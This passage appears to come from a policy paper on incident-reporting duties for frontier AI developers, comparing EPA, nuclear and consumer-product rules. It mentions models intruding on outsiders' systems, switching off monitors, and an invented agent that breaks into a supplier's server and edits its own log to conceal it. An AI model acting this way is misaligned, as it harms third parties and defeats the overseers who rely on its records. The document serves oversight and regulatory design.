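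The narrow wording would have covered all the intrusions of 2026, including Google's, and would be much easier to apply. But it would probably have missed GPT-6.1 Astra, and it would miss a future model that attacked outsiders only in Anthropic's new exercise. The broad wording covers both. A developer that refuses to release a model because it deceives people could hardly argue that its results don't support a conclusion of misalignment. The law could adopt the broad wording and use the narrow list to specify conduct that always triggers the duty to report.

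For safeguards, the narrow trigger would be:

> A frontier developer must report if a person gets past a safeguard and obtains help that could contribute to mass harm; if a safeguard against mass harm that the developer has described to the authority or the public was not operating while anyone other than its testers could use the model; or if a person or a model copies or alters a model's weights without authorisation.

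The broad trigger would include weaknesses that nobody has exploited:

> A frontier developer must report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a safeguard against mass harm is missing, or is materially less effective than the developer has told the authority or the public. The developer need not report a weakness if it corrected the weakness, and confirmed the correction by testing, before anyone other than its testers could use the model. The report must describe the effect and extent of the failure but leave out how to exploit it, unless the authority asks for the method.

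The choice between narrow and broad wording is closer for safeguards than for misalignment. The narrow wording already covers stolen weights, successful misuse and the missing contractor filters. The broad wording adds findings such as the monitor that flagged only 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but it would also lead to many arguments about how effective a filter has to be. A legislature worried about receiving too many reports could begin with the narrow wording for safeguards and the broad wording for misalignment, since a list of forbidden conduct is more likely to miss a new kind of misbehaviour than to miss a switched-off filter.

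## Who must report, whose knowledge counts and when the clock starts

The EPA's guidance on section 8(e) treats a chemical company as having obtained information once an officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance of that information" has obtained it. Managers therefore can't plead ignorance of what their own scientists know. In the January example, the clock would have started when the first employee who understood biology read the panel's ratings, even if the chief executive heard about them a month later. The rule works less well when no employee has read the result, as often happens at companies that run tests automatically and use AI models to review the output.

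### Personal duties inside the company

The chemical duty also binds employees personally. Anyone at the company who can appreciate the significance of a finding must make sure that the EPA receives it. An employer can relieve its staff of this burden by setting up an internal reporting procedure, publicising it and actually using it. The procedure must at least:

- specify which information officers and employees have to submit;
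- explain how to prepare a submission and which official should get it;
- mention the federal penalties for failing to report;
- tell the employee promptly, in writing, what the company did with the submission and, if the company did not send it to the EPA, that the employee has a protected right to do so.

An employee who follows the procedure has met the duty. At a company without such a procedure, an employee who tells a manager remains responsible until the report reaches the EPA. The officials in charge of the company's reporting remain personally liable in either case.

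The written reply is the part most worth copying. Without it, a researcher at an AI developer who passes on a worrying transcript might never learn whether anyone outside the company saw it. The reply also creates a dated record of any decision not to report. SB 53 gives some employees a weaker version. According to LawAI, a developer must send monthly updates to people who use its anonymous internal channel.

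Researchers who could be personally fined for staying silent might read fewer transcripts or describe them more vaguely. The internal procedure removes most of their fear of being fined, because they only have to send one message to the right official to meet their duty. The risk stays with the people who decide whether to report.

Two other American reporting rules put more weight on senior people. 10 CFR Part 21 covers firms that build, run or supply nuclear facilities. Its underlying statute places the duty to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on individual directors and responsible officers, according to the NRC's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*. Under the rule for unsafe consumer products (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), the chief executive should sign written reports unless the company has filed a written delegation.

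Naming one responsible officer at an AI developer would make it harder for a committee to hold back a finding. But the officer could arrange not to hear about it, so the law also has to count what junior staff know.

The duty should also count what a developer's staff know collectively. Suppose a biology team finds that a model without filters gives excellent help with pathogens, while an engineer notices that the filters have not been running on contractor traffic. Each might reasonably think the problem is minor. The EPA's guidance attributes both pieces of information to the company, but does not clearly settle when the clock starts if nobody has put them together. The consumer-product rule comes closer to an answer, because it treats a firm as knowing what a reasonable person in its position would know after taking due care.

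### Findings that no person has read

The clock clearly starts when a safety researcher reads a transcript and sees that a model has switched off its monitor. A contractor who labels hundreds of transcripts a day might read the same one without knowing that the monitor was supposed to be on. That would probably not start it, unless the company had trained the contractor to look for such behavior.

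An automated test may save its results to a server where nobody opens them. The EPA's guidance is ambiguous about whether a company has then obtained the information. Under the guidance, a person obtains information on coming into "possession" of it, which suggests that a saved file is enough, but a business obtains it when a capable employee does, which suggests that somebody has to open the file.

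A fair test would start the clock when a reasonable review would have found the problem, judged by the methods available at the time. This is close to the EPA's prudent-person rule. Starting the clock when a developer first holds the evidence would have made Anthropic late by February in reporting its fourth intrusion, which it did not find until August. Starting it only when a person reads the evidence would let a developer avoid the duty by not looking. In January, few developers might have thought to search old hacking exercises for real victims, but it was an obvious step after OpenAI disclosed its agents' hack in July.

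The hardest case is a test that an AI agent runs or reviews. Suppose the agent writes "the model disabled its monitor in 3 of 200 runs" and files the note in a folder. The agent may be better than most employees at appreciating what the result means, but it is not an officer or an employee, and the EPA's definition of a "person" covers only human beings, businesses and public bodies. Read literally, the chemical rule would let a developer have AI models do all its reading and obtain no information until a human opened the folder.

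The law should therefore treat an automated flag as information the developer has obtained. The main objection is that automated review can raise too many false alarms for a report on every flag to be useful. If a reviewing model checks a million transcripts a day, wrongly flags one in a thousand, and catches nine of the ten that are truly serious, the developer gets about 1,009 flags a day, of which fewer than 1% are real.

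A flag could instead start a short checking period. The developer could close most flags with a second automated check, as long as it kept a record and had people examine a sample of the closed ones. It should not be able to rely on the absence of a warning from a reviewer it knows to be poor, such as the Anthropic monitor that missed nearly all of Mythos 5's actions.

### Outside evaluators

The reporting duty in chemical law does not cover independent laboratories, but the EPA holds a company responsible for finding out what its "officers, employees, and agents" have learned. The five biologists in the January example may well be the developer's agents in this sense, so the developer could not safely leave the ratings in their notebooks unread.

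The nuclear rule goes further by counting safety-related testing and consulting as part of the component they concern, so a firm that supplies these services can owe the duty itself. If a supplier finds a problem but cannot judge how serious it is, it must tell its customers within five working days of realising that it cannot, according to eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*.

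One reason to extend the reporting duty to AI evaluators is that they often learn of adverse findings first and have no product to launch. But they need the developer's permission to do their work, and a developer that expected its evaluator to go to the government might hire a less thorough one or give it less access. Evaluators also see only part of the evidence and may not know what the authority has already been told. Many sign confidentiality agreements, and LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation.

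The consumer-product rule contains a good compromise. A retailer that receives reportable information from a manufacturer must pass it to the regulator unless the manufacturer says it has already reported it. An AI evaluator could similarly send its findings to the developer, ask for confirmation that the authority knows about them, and report them itself if none came within 30 days.

In Google's case, Irregular, which ran the test, says it notified the developers in late July. Under this rule, it would have had to tell an authority by late August unless Google confirmed that it had already reported the finding. The law would have to override any confidentiality clause that forbade such a report, or the developer could use one to block it.

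### Cloud providers, deployers and open-weight developers

A cloud provider rents out the computers on which a developer trains and runs its models. It normally can't see test results, and its customers would object if it tried to. But it might be the first to notice a huge unexplained transfer from the servers that hold a model's weights. Its duty could be limited to reporting signs of theft that it comes across in its ordinary work, with no obligation to inspect anything.

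Companies that deploy a model or fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes) can learn things about it that the developer cannot. If a drug company fine-tunes a model on its own chemical data and finds that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests, the company should have to tell the developer, as an evaluator would. If the fine-tuning itself created the danger, the company should have the full reporting duty, much as section 8(e) covers companies that process a chemical as well as those that make it.

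The objection to covering companies that deploy models is that there are thousands of them and few could judge such a finding, so the authority might receive many trivial complaints, such as reports of rude chatbots. Limiting the duty to companies whose staff can understand the significance of the information would exclude most of them. The consumer-product rule also makes reporting easier for retailers, which can comply by writing to the manufacturer and sending the regulator a copy.

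Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so they can't watch how people use the copies and will often know less than a company that runs its model as an online service. A duty based on knowledge already avoids blaming them for ignorance, and their limited view is no reason to exempt them from reporting what they do know. They also can't recall a model after release, so a finding is most useful to the authority before then.

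Copying the EPA's exemption for chemicals a company no longer makes would also be a mistake, because copies of an open-weight model can keep running worldwide after its developer stops supporting it. If the developer is abroad, the local company that hosts its model may be the only one a regulator can reach. Section 8(e) covers importers, and an AI law could cover such hosts in a similar way, though they may have little access to the developer's test results, a problem importers complained about in 1977.

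### What should start the clock

A deadline of 72 hours can be slower than one of 30 days if the company controls when it begins.

| Starting point | Where it appears | How a company could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Possession of the information | Part of the EPA's definition | It could not, but it might be late before it had a chance to read its own records |
| Facts that support a reasonable belief | New York; the consumer-product rule is similar | By arguing that the facts were ambiguous |
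| Discovery | California, undefined; the nuclear rule, with a definition | By arguing over the date, or putting off the paperwork |
| A formal determination | New York, as an alternative | By putting off the meeting |

The nuclear rule unusually dates "discovery" from the completion of the document that first identifies the problem. This gives inspectors a date they can check, but if an engineer knows about a fault and takes three weeks to finish the form, the clock starts three weeks late. But because the definition does not specify who writes the document, a report that an AI reviewer generated within the company's evaluation procedure might count, and the clock could start before any person had read the finding.

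Reasonable belief is the best basis for an AI law because it depends on what the facts support rather than on when the company chooses to act. This standard needs the attribution rules above, or the company could argue about whose belief matters.

### One deadline or several stages

The EPA gives companies a single period of 30 calendar days, in which they have to understand the finding, decide whether to report it and write the report. The nuclear rule divides the work into stages:

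1. The firm has 60 days from discovery to evaluate whether the problem could create a substantial safety hazard. If it can't finish in time, it must send the NRC an interim report by the end of those 60 days, describing the problem and saying when the evaluation will be complete.
2. If the evaluation finds a defect, a director or responsible officer must hear of it within five working days.
3. The NRC must then receive a first notice within two days, and a written report within 30 days of the officer being told.

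Staged reporting suits engineering problems, where it can take weeks to learn whether a part made of the wrong steel would fail. It would also suit AI findings whose cause is unclear. The interim report is particularly useful because it stops a company from keeping a question open indefinitely. In the January example, management could have kept ordering new tests, but it would have had to tell the authority what it was testing and why. The weakness is that the first stage is long enough for a developer to train and release another model.

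These periods may change. The NRC has proposed to "clarify and update" its rules on reporting defects (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The final rule is expected on March 31, 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

The consumer-product rule sets a much shorter deadline. A firm should report within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product is dangerous. The regulator normally allows up to five days for an employee's information to reach the chief executive or the official responsible for reporting. If the information is not clearly reportable, the firm may investigate, normally for no more than ten days. Weekends and holidays don't count.

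At the end of those ten days, the regulator treats the firm as having considered everything a diligent investigation would have found, so the firm gains nothing by investigating slowly. A firm can also report at once while denying that its product is dangerous. An AI developer would find it easier to report early if it could do the same.

### One break-in under each clock

In this invented case, a developer uses an AI agent for its own programming work. On Monday, March 1, 2027, the agent breaks into a software supplier's server and edits its own activity log to hide the break-in. An automated reviewer flags the log that night, but nobody opens the flag until noon on Monday, March 8, when a safety researcher reads the log and sees what happened. She finishes a memo on Thursday, March 18. A committee classifies the episode as a reportable incident on Monday, April 12.

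To compare only the clocks, we assume that the episode meets every rule's trigger, the developer has signed the EU Code, nobody is in imminent danger, and the nuclear firm would need all the time it is allowed.

| Rule | Clock starts | Time allowed | Latest lawful report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | March 8, when the facts support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Noon on March 11 |
| EU Code of Practice | March 8, when the developer learns of the model's involvement | 5 days | March 13 |
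| Consumer-product rule | March 8, when a capable employee receives the information | 5 working days to pass it up, 10 to investigate, then 24 hours | March 30 |
| EPA rule | March 8, when a capable employee obtains the information | 30 calendar days | April 7 |
| California | "Discovery", on March 8 or arguably April 12 | 15 days | March 23 or arguably April 27 |
| Nuclear rule | March 18, when the researcher completes the memo | 60 days, then 5 working days, then 2 days | May 26 |
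| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date |

California's 15-day deadline could therefore fall almost three weeks after the EPA's 30-day deadline. If the break-in was clearly reportable, the firm would have no reason to investigate, and its consumer-product deadline would move up to March 16. The nuclear rule would, oddly, require an interim report by May 17 from a firm that had not finished its evaluation, nine days before a firm that finished on the last day had to give notice.

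If the automated flag counted as knowledge, the New York, EU Code, consumer-product and EPA dates would all be a week earlier. If the researcher had been on leave, or nobody had been assigned to read the flags, the gap could have lasted months, as Anthropic's did.

None of these deadlines depends on when the developer plans to release its model. If OpenAI had not fixed the fault that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, it could have met a 30-day deadline by reporting the fault twelve days after the public began using the model. A report about an unreleased model should be due by the end of the ordinary period or before release, whichever comes first.

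### Narrow and broad wordings

A narrow provision would keep the EPA's approach and bind only the developer and its staff:

> A frontier developer must report within 30 days after an officer or employee capable of appreciating the significance of reportable information first learns of it. The developer must maintain a procedure for submitting such information to a named officer, who is personally responsible for reporting it. An employee who follows the procedure has no further duty and must receive a written reply stating whether the developer reported the information.

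A broad provision would keep the internal procedure, count automated flags and add stages:

> A frontier developer obtains information when someone who works for it and can appreciate the information's significance learns of it, or when an automated system that tests or monitors its models flags it. The developer is also treated as knowing what a reasonable review of its records would have shown. It must notify the authority within two working days of having reasonable support for a reportable conclusion. If it has not ruled out such a conclusion ten working days after obtaining the information, it must send an interim notice. A full report is due 30 days after the first notice of either kind. If the model is unreleased, any notice must reach the authority before release. A notice is not an admission.

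The broad version would also cover other companies:

> An outside evaluator, or a company that adapts, hosts or deploys a frontier model, must send the developer any reportable information within five working days of obtaining it. If the developer does not confirm within 30 days that it has told the authority, the sender must do so. No contract may prevent this. This paragraph does not require anyone to search for information.

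Under the narrow wording, the developer in the break-in case would have until April 7 to report. Under the broad wording, it would have to send a first notice by March 10, two working days after the researcher read the log. If she had never opened the flag, the clock would not have started under the narrow wording, but the broad wording would still have required an interim notice by March 15.

The broad wording would cost developers more, mainly because they would have to check their flags within ten working days. But that requirement is the one a legislature should be most reluctant to drop, because the share of testing that no human reads is likely to grow. The duties on deployers and cloud providers could wait, because they would cover many more companies, and the developer or its evaluator will be the first to know about most findings on a model's capabilities or behaviour.

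## Who receives the reports and what happens to them

Even a prompt and complete report achieves little if the authority files it where nobody looks. Something similar happened at the EPA after 2018. The agency had posted 481 substantial-risk notices on ChemView, its public database, in 2017 and another 569 in 2018. The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* reported in November 2021 that the agency had posted only one since 2018, although companies had kept submitting them.

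### How the EPA stopped publishing

The immediate cause was that the employee who updated the database had retired, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Resumes Posting Chemical Risk Data to Agency Website* (2022). Crunden (2022) reported in *EPA's failure to disclose chemical health risks draws ire* that the job was still vacant in late 2021. The agency said posting was a "very manual process" and that it lacked the money and staff to do it.

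Another factor was that in 2019 the EPA moved some of the staff who had been entering the notices to work on a new online tool, which lets companies follow their products through the approval process. The agency admitted that it had prioritized the tool but denied specifically diverting money to it. Some observers suspect that the chemical industry had lobbied against publication, though The Intercept cites no direct evidence of this.

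Two EPA scientists, speaking anonymously, said that the notices were "going into a black hole". They said that the internal database holding them was hard to search and that staff assessing the same chemicals rarely or never used them. The EPA denied this and said that its staff promptly reviewed every notice. Both accounts could be largely true. One employee might screen a notice on arrival, and another, assessing the chemical two years later, might never find it in a database that the agency conceded could be "cumbersome".

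The history of GenX, the chemical DuPont introduced to replace PFOA, supports the scientists. Between 2006 and 2013, DuPont sent the EPA 16 notices about GenX, including studies that found cancer and reproductive problems in animals. The EPA had published these notices on ChemView, yet it seemed unaware of them when The Intercept wrote about them in 2016. In October 2021, the EPA judged GenX to be very toxic, relying largely on those same studies. By then GenX had entered the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina. This time DuPont had reported its findings, but apparently nobody had the job of deciding what to do about them.

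Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents EPA scientists, sued the EPA for the missing notices on January 4, 2022. *EPA Belatedly Posts Industry Chemical Safety Warnings* (PEER, 2022) reports that the agency began posting them three weeks later. By that November the agency had posted 3,900 records, more than 3,300 of them from the three-year gap, and promised to aim to publish notices within a week of receiving them (EPA, 2022). PEER had estimated the backlog at about 1,300 notices, so the EPA may have been counting several records for some of them. The speed of the change suggests that the agency could have found the resources earlier.

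### Whether reports would flood the authority

The Frontier Model Forum objects that with broad triggers, serious reports would get lost among trivial ones. Section 8(e) has a broad trigger, and the EPA's 2026 paperwork filing, *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, estimates the resulting work. It projects 552 notices a year from about 35 companies, up from 343 notices in the previous estimate. Each notice takes a company about 50 hours and costs it roughly $5,000, and an EPA employee then spends 7.1 hours on it. Including a few voluntary notices, the EPA's work totals 3,963 hours a year, or about two full-time employees, and costs half a million dollars.

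The figure of 552 chemical notices is near the middle of the range that O'Brien and colleagues expected for AI capability reports, which was 100 to 1,000 a year. AI reports would take longer to read, because each may concern a new model and an unfamiliar test. If each took ten times as long as a chemical notice, 1,000 reports a year would need about 40 full-time staff, and 100 would need four. Forty is slightly more than the 36 people in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit, but it is a small number for a national regulator.

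These numbers are better evidence that an authority could handle the workload than that it would notice something important. The EPA's seven hours cover only a first screening, which leaves out other toxicity data on the chemical and how many people are exposed to it. Sixteen notices about GenX could each go through such a process without anyone reading them together. An AI authority should therefore keep one running file for each developer, covering successive models, and make one official responsible for it. That official would see all three reports if a developer disclosed slightly better help with biology in March, a weak filter in May and a jailbreak in June.

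### What to keep secret, and for how long

Under section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company generally cannot keep a health and safety study confidential once the chemical is on sale, though it can withhold the parts that would reveal how it makes the chemical or the proportions in a mixture. California's SB 53 takes the opposite approach and exempts whole incident reports and risk summaries from the state's public-records law, regardless of their content or age.

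For decades, companies used a large loophole in the chemical rule by claiming the chemical's name as a trade secret, so the public could read that a chemical caused tumours but not which one. In 2010 the EPA announced that it would review these claims and publish the names when it found no good reason for secrecy. A company that wants confidentiality must now supply a second copy of the notice that can be published. If a company doesn't claim confidentiality, the EPA can post the notice without warning it first.

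An AI law could not copy this openness in full. A toxicity study shows that a substance kills rats, whereas a transcript from a biology evaluation might show someone how to make a pathogen. But the fact that a model gave dangerous help is much less hazardous than the help itself, so the authority can give different readers different amounts of detail. For the January panel of biologists, the tiers might look like this:

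| Reader | When | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared technical staff at the authority | At once | All five ratings, the attack scenarios and the model's answers |
| Other governments and agencies | Within 10 working days | Three of five experts rated an unreleased model's help highly; the developer is running more tests |
| The public | On the model's release, or after 90 days if that comes first | The developer has reported expert-level help in biology from a model tested without safeguards, and what the authority did about it |

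**Hazardous details** are the easiest of the three concerns to handle, because only the first group needs them. Even those staff could read the most hazardous transcripts on the developer's premises, which would keep the transcripts out of a government database that spies would want to steal. The public notice should name the general subject, such as biology, but not the step of an attack where the model helped most.

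**Trade secrets** are harder to handle because a report on an unreleased model reveals to rivals and investors that the model exists and roughly how good it is. The law could let the developer withhold the model's name until release and its training methods permanently. But it should never treat the name of a released model or the kind of danger as a trade secret. Otherwise developers could repeat the chemical companies' tactic, and the public wouldn't learn which model was involved or what danger it posed.

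**The public's interest** sometimes requires faster disclosure than the table allows. If a model breaks into a company's servers, the victim needs to know that day. Publication also lets outsiders notice what the authority has missed. In 2019 The Intercept searched ChemView and found notices about 40 new chemicals in the same family as PFOA, all of which the EPA had allowed onto the market.

In other cases 90 days is too short. A March 2027 notice naming the cryptographic algorithms that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found to be weak could help attackers, because the companies themselves won't finish switching to newer algorithms until mid-2027. The authority needs the power to postpone publishing such details, but each postponement should expire unless a senior official renews it in writing. The EPA stayed silent for three years, under two presidents, partly because publishing took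 effort that staying silent did not.

### The free-speech objection

American developers could challenge the duty under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. If a law made a company announce that its model could help cause mass harm, the company could argue that the state was forcing it to take one side of a scientific dispute. The usual reply is that a confidential report, like a tax return, gives information to the government without making the company say anything in public.

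That reply is sound but may not be enough. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California considered a state law requiring online businesses to report on how their services might harm children. The court held that the First Amendment applied even though the reports were confidential, and that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. It objected mainly that the law made businesses give opinions on whether children might see harmful content, and so judge lawful speech on the state's behalf. It accepted that a duty to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be permissible.

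A report that an agent broke into a server looks like the acceptable kind. A report on a chatbot's answers about pathogens is harder to classify, because a developer might argue that the answers are speech. A drafter can reduce the danger by asking mainly for facts, such as scores, expert ratings and logs, and by letting the developer attach its own interpretation. The authority should also write the public notice, so that developers don't have to publish warnings they disagree with.

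### Which body should receive reports

The authority that receives the reports needs technical staff, secure systems, and either the power to act or a quick route to someone who has it. None of the current candidates clearly has all three.

| Recipient | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| California's emergency-services office (Cal OES) | It already deals with emergencies and works with police and other agencies | It has no express power to demand the assessment behind a summary |
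| DIGIT, in New York's financial regulator | Its parent department is used to supervising companies through confidential filings, and it can make rules | It is new, and models are a long way from banking |
| EU AI Office | It can demand documents and evaluate models, and the Commission can restrict or recall them | It has few evaluators, and its authority over unreleased models is disputed |
| A new body in the US Department of Commerce | It could combine the department's existing AI testers with staff cleared to see classified information | Congress has not created it, and the department's job includes promoting American business |

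The federal body would be the best place for full reports from American developers, because biological and cyber findings often need comparison with intelligence that a state office cannot see. Its conflict of interest is a drawback. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the EPA scientists who complained about the pizza tracker thought their agency had begun to treat companies as its customers. Giving the new body's head a fixed term and a separate budget would help. Sending summaries to the states and the AI Office would also help, because a neglectful agency could then no longer bury a finding on its own.

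### What Congress was considering in December 2026

Four proposals would send reports to the Commerce Department, and none had become law by early December. The least ambitious, the AI Incident Reporting Act, is the closest to an adverse-finding duty. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovery. The department would set the thresholds after consulting developers, and would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Companies could send an incomplete first report and add to it later, according to the Office of Rep. Moran. If the department adopted the developers' own thresholds, the bill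 would have the weaknesses of using them as a trigger.

The other three, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*, would regulate models more broadly. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the most specific about reporting. Its July text set a 72-hour deadline, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Members of the public could use the same confidential channel, but the bill did not protect employees who used it from being fired. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, so some of these terms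 may have changed. Most of the triggers in the July text could be met without any harm, but all were events, so the January panel would not have met them.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking. A licence application would presumably have to include bad test results, so the regulator would see them without a separate duty to report. Licensing would not obviously help with models a developer kept for its own use, or with findings it made after approval.

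**The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also require incident reporting, but the announcement (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) gives no trigger or deadline for reports. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but note that most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

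A reporting duty needs much less preparation than a licensing system, so Congress could bring it into force first. Section 8(e) took effect less than three months after the President signed the Act.

### What a report should set in motion

Section 8(e) does not itself require the EPA to act on the notices it receives. The agency says it screens every notice to set priorities and pass some to other offices, but that a notice does not necessarily lead to regulatory action. Notices may still change what companies do. Many companies have told the EPA that the findings they reported led them to warn workers and customers, revise labels, run more studies or stop production. These are the companies' own accounts, and some companies might have done the same without a duty to report.

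Section 4(f) of the 1976 Act did impose a deadline on the agency. If information indicated to the EPA that a chemical might pose a significant risk of serious or widespread harm from cancer, gene mutations or birth defects, it had 180 days to start appropriate action or publish a finding that the risk was not unreasonable. An AI law could set a similar but shorter deadline. Within 30 days, the authority would have to decide whether to take no action, ask for more information or tests, warn others, or refer the case to a body that can restrict the model, and it would have to record its reasons.

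The January panel should probably ask for a larger group of experts before March. That would be a small burden on the developer, which would no longer decide alone when it had tested enough.

Officials could still mark every report "no action". Written reasons make this riskier for them, because an inspector or a legislative committee can read the reasons after something goes wrong. A developer might also treat the authority's silence as permission and cite it in court, so the law should say that silence is neither approval nor a defence.

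If the law only requires developers to report before release, a company could send its report in the morning and release the model at noon. Requiring a wait of ten working days between the two would give the authority time to read the report. Developers would object that this turns a reporting duty into a licence, and that a company might avoid tests close to launch for fear of a delay. But the wait is short, and it ends automatically unless a body with separate legal powers intervenes. The law could also let the authority end it early for minor findings.

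### Narrow and broad wordings

A narrow provision would keep reports confidential and ask little of the authority:

The authority must acknowledge each report within five working days and keep it confidential. It may share the report with any public body that can protect it equally well. Each year it must publish the number of reports it received, the kinds of danger they described and the action it took.

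A broad provision would set up the tiers and require a decision:

> A developer must send the authority a full report and a summary without hazardous details or trade secrets. The name of a released model and the kind of danger are not trade secrets. The authority must give the full report only to cleared staff and, within ten working days, send the summary to the governments and agencies listed in this Act. Within 30 days it must decide in writing what action to take, if any. The developer may not release the model until ten working days after reporting, unless the authority allows it sooner, and may not treat the authority's silence as approval. The authority must publish a notice, in its own words, 90 days after the report or, if the model was unreleased when reported, on its release if that is earlier. If people need the information to protect themselves, the authority must tell them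 at once. A senior official may postpone disclosing hazardous details for 90 days at a time, giving written reasons to the legislature.

If the authority receives the panel's ratings on Monday, January 25, 2027, it must acknowledge them by February 1 under the narrow wording, and the public might see them a year later as one report counted in a total. Under the broad wording, other governments receive the summary by February 8, the authority decides by February 24 what to do, and the public notice comes out on the day of the March release.

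The broad wording needs more staff and creates more copies that could leak. A legislature worried about leaks could drop the summaries for foreign governments at first, and one worried about delaying releases could drop the standstill. The written decision is worth keeping either way. Publishing the GenX notices did not make anyone at the EPA act on them, but a 30-day deadline would at least have forced an official to read the first one in 2006 and sign a decision to do nothing.

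## How to check that nothing was withheld

If a developer reports nothing, officials can't tell whether it withheld a finding or had none to report. A late or vague report at least gives them a document to question. The EPA learned of DuPont's blood results about twenty years late, through the residents' lawsuit. Lawsuits are less likely to reveal a withheld AI evaluation, because a bad result rarely gives anyone grounds to sue.

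A developer that wanted to hide the January panel could keep honest records and not report them. It could also write a misleading summary, such as "expert panel: no clear concerns", or avoid creating records of the panel by asking the biologists for their views over the phone and paying them as general consultants. Most checks are much better at detecting concealment when honest records exist than when records are missing.

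### Registering tests before they run

Under a register, the developer would have to tell the authority about each planned test of capabilities, alignment or safeguards before it began, giving the model, the method, the number of participants and the expected end date. The developer would later add the result, or its reason for abandoning the test. American law requires the sponsors of many drug trials to register them because companies used to publish the trials that went well and withhold the others. For the January model, the register would list six automated tests and a panel of biologists. If the developer's report covered only the automated tests, an official who knew no biology could still see that the panel was missing.

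A developer can't register tests it hasn't planned, such as prompts a researcher tries on the spur of the moment. Automated tests may run thousands of times a day, but one entry could cover a whole family of them if the software logged every run. To make later edits to the log detectable, the developer could send the authority a daily hash, a short code calculated from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, but changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. An inspector visiting in June could recalculate the hash for a log from January and compare it with the one the authority received at the time.

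A hash can't reveal that a log was false from the start, or that the software never logged a run. An inspector could look for unlogged runs in the developer's computing records. If those show 4,000 chip-hours of testing in January and the logged runs account for only 3,000, the developer has to explain the other 1,000. But five biologists typing questions use almost no computing power, so this comparison would not find an expert panel that the developer had left out of the log.

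### Keeping the evidence

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to keep records as well as report. Under section 8(c), they must record significant adverse reactions that anyone alleges a chemical caused, even without proof. These records include consumers' complaints, workers' illnesses and reports of environmental damage. Companies must keep those about employees' health for 30 years and the others for five, and must show them to the EPA on request. The dizzy workers' complaints in March would probably have gone into these records two months before the rat result made them reportable.

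An AI developer's file would hold findings that fell below the reporting threshold and the transcripts and score sheets behind them. It would also record who made each decision not to report, what evidence they had, and why they thought the law didn't require a report. A developer could fill in the reasons with boilerplate, but if a manager had written "not material" many times in a row, an inspector could start with those decisions.

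Old transcripts are worth keeping because developers get better at searching them. Anthropic discovered its fourth intrusion, by then seven months old, only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. If the company had deleted its test logs after six months, the evidence would have been lost. The wider search that followed suggests that even a huge archive is usable. An initial scan narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed.

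Requiring developers to keep everything would be bad for privacy, because users' conversations contain medical questions and company secrets. The rule could cover tests, internal use, and user conversations only when a monitor has flagged them. Five years would be long enough to keep most of these records, but the developer should keep records of its decisions not to report for as long as the authority can bring a case over them.

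A named officer could also certify every six months that the developer had reported everything it should. Certification would not itself reveal withheld findings, but an officer who could be prosecuted for knowingly lying is likely to ask the biology team before signing. Certification offers little protection against a poor search. DuPont's submission to the EPA's audit programme left out the 1981 blood results even though the programme required such a certificate.

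### Inspections, and the FTC's demands

Section 11 of the Act lets the EPA inspect places where companies make, process or store chemicals. Inspectors show their credentials, hand over a written notice, and can then examine anything that bears on compliance, including files. But they can't examine financial, sales, pricing, personnel or most research data unless the notice describes it with reasonable specificity. The agency can also subpoena documents and testimony, as it did to get Elementis's lung cancer study, and can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena.

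The special protection for research data would be a serious flaw in an AI law, because nearly every adverse finding is research data. An inspector who had to describe a finding in advance would need to know roughly what the developer was hiding. An AI law should open the register, the test records and the file of decisions to any inspection, and reserve the stricter notice for material such as training methods. It should also cover records wherever the developer keeps them, since they may be on rented servers in another state.

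Even without a reporting law, a regulator can subpoena developers' safety records. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the demands, and the agency confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, and each runs to more than 50 pages, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). On October 26, the FTC also demanded that Anthropic executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs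 testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

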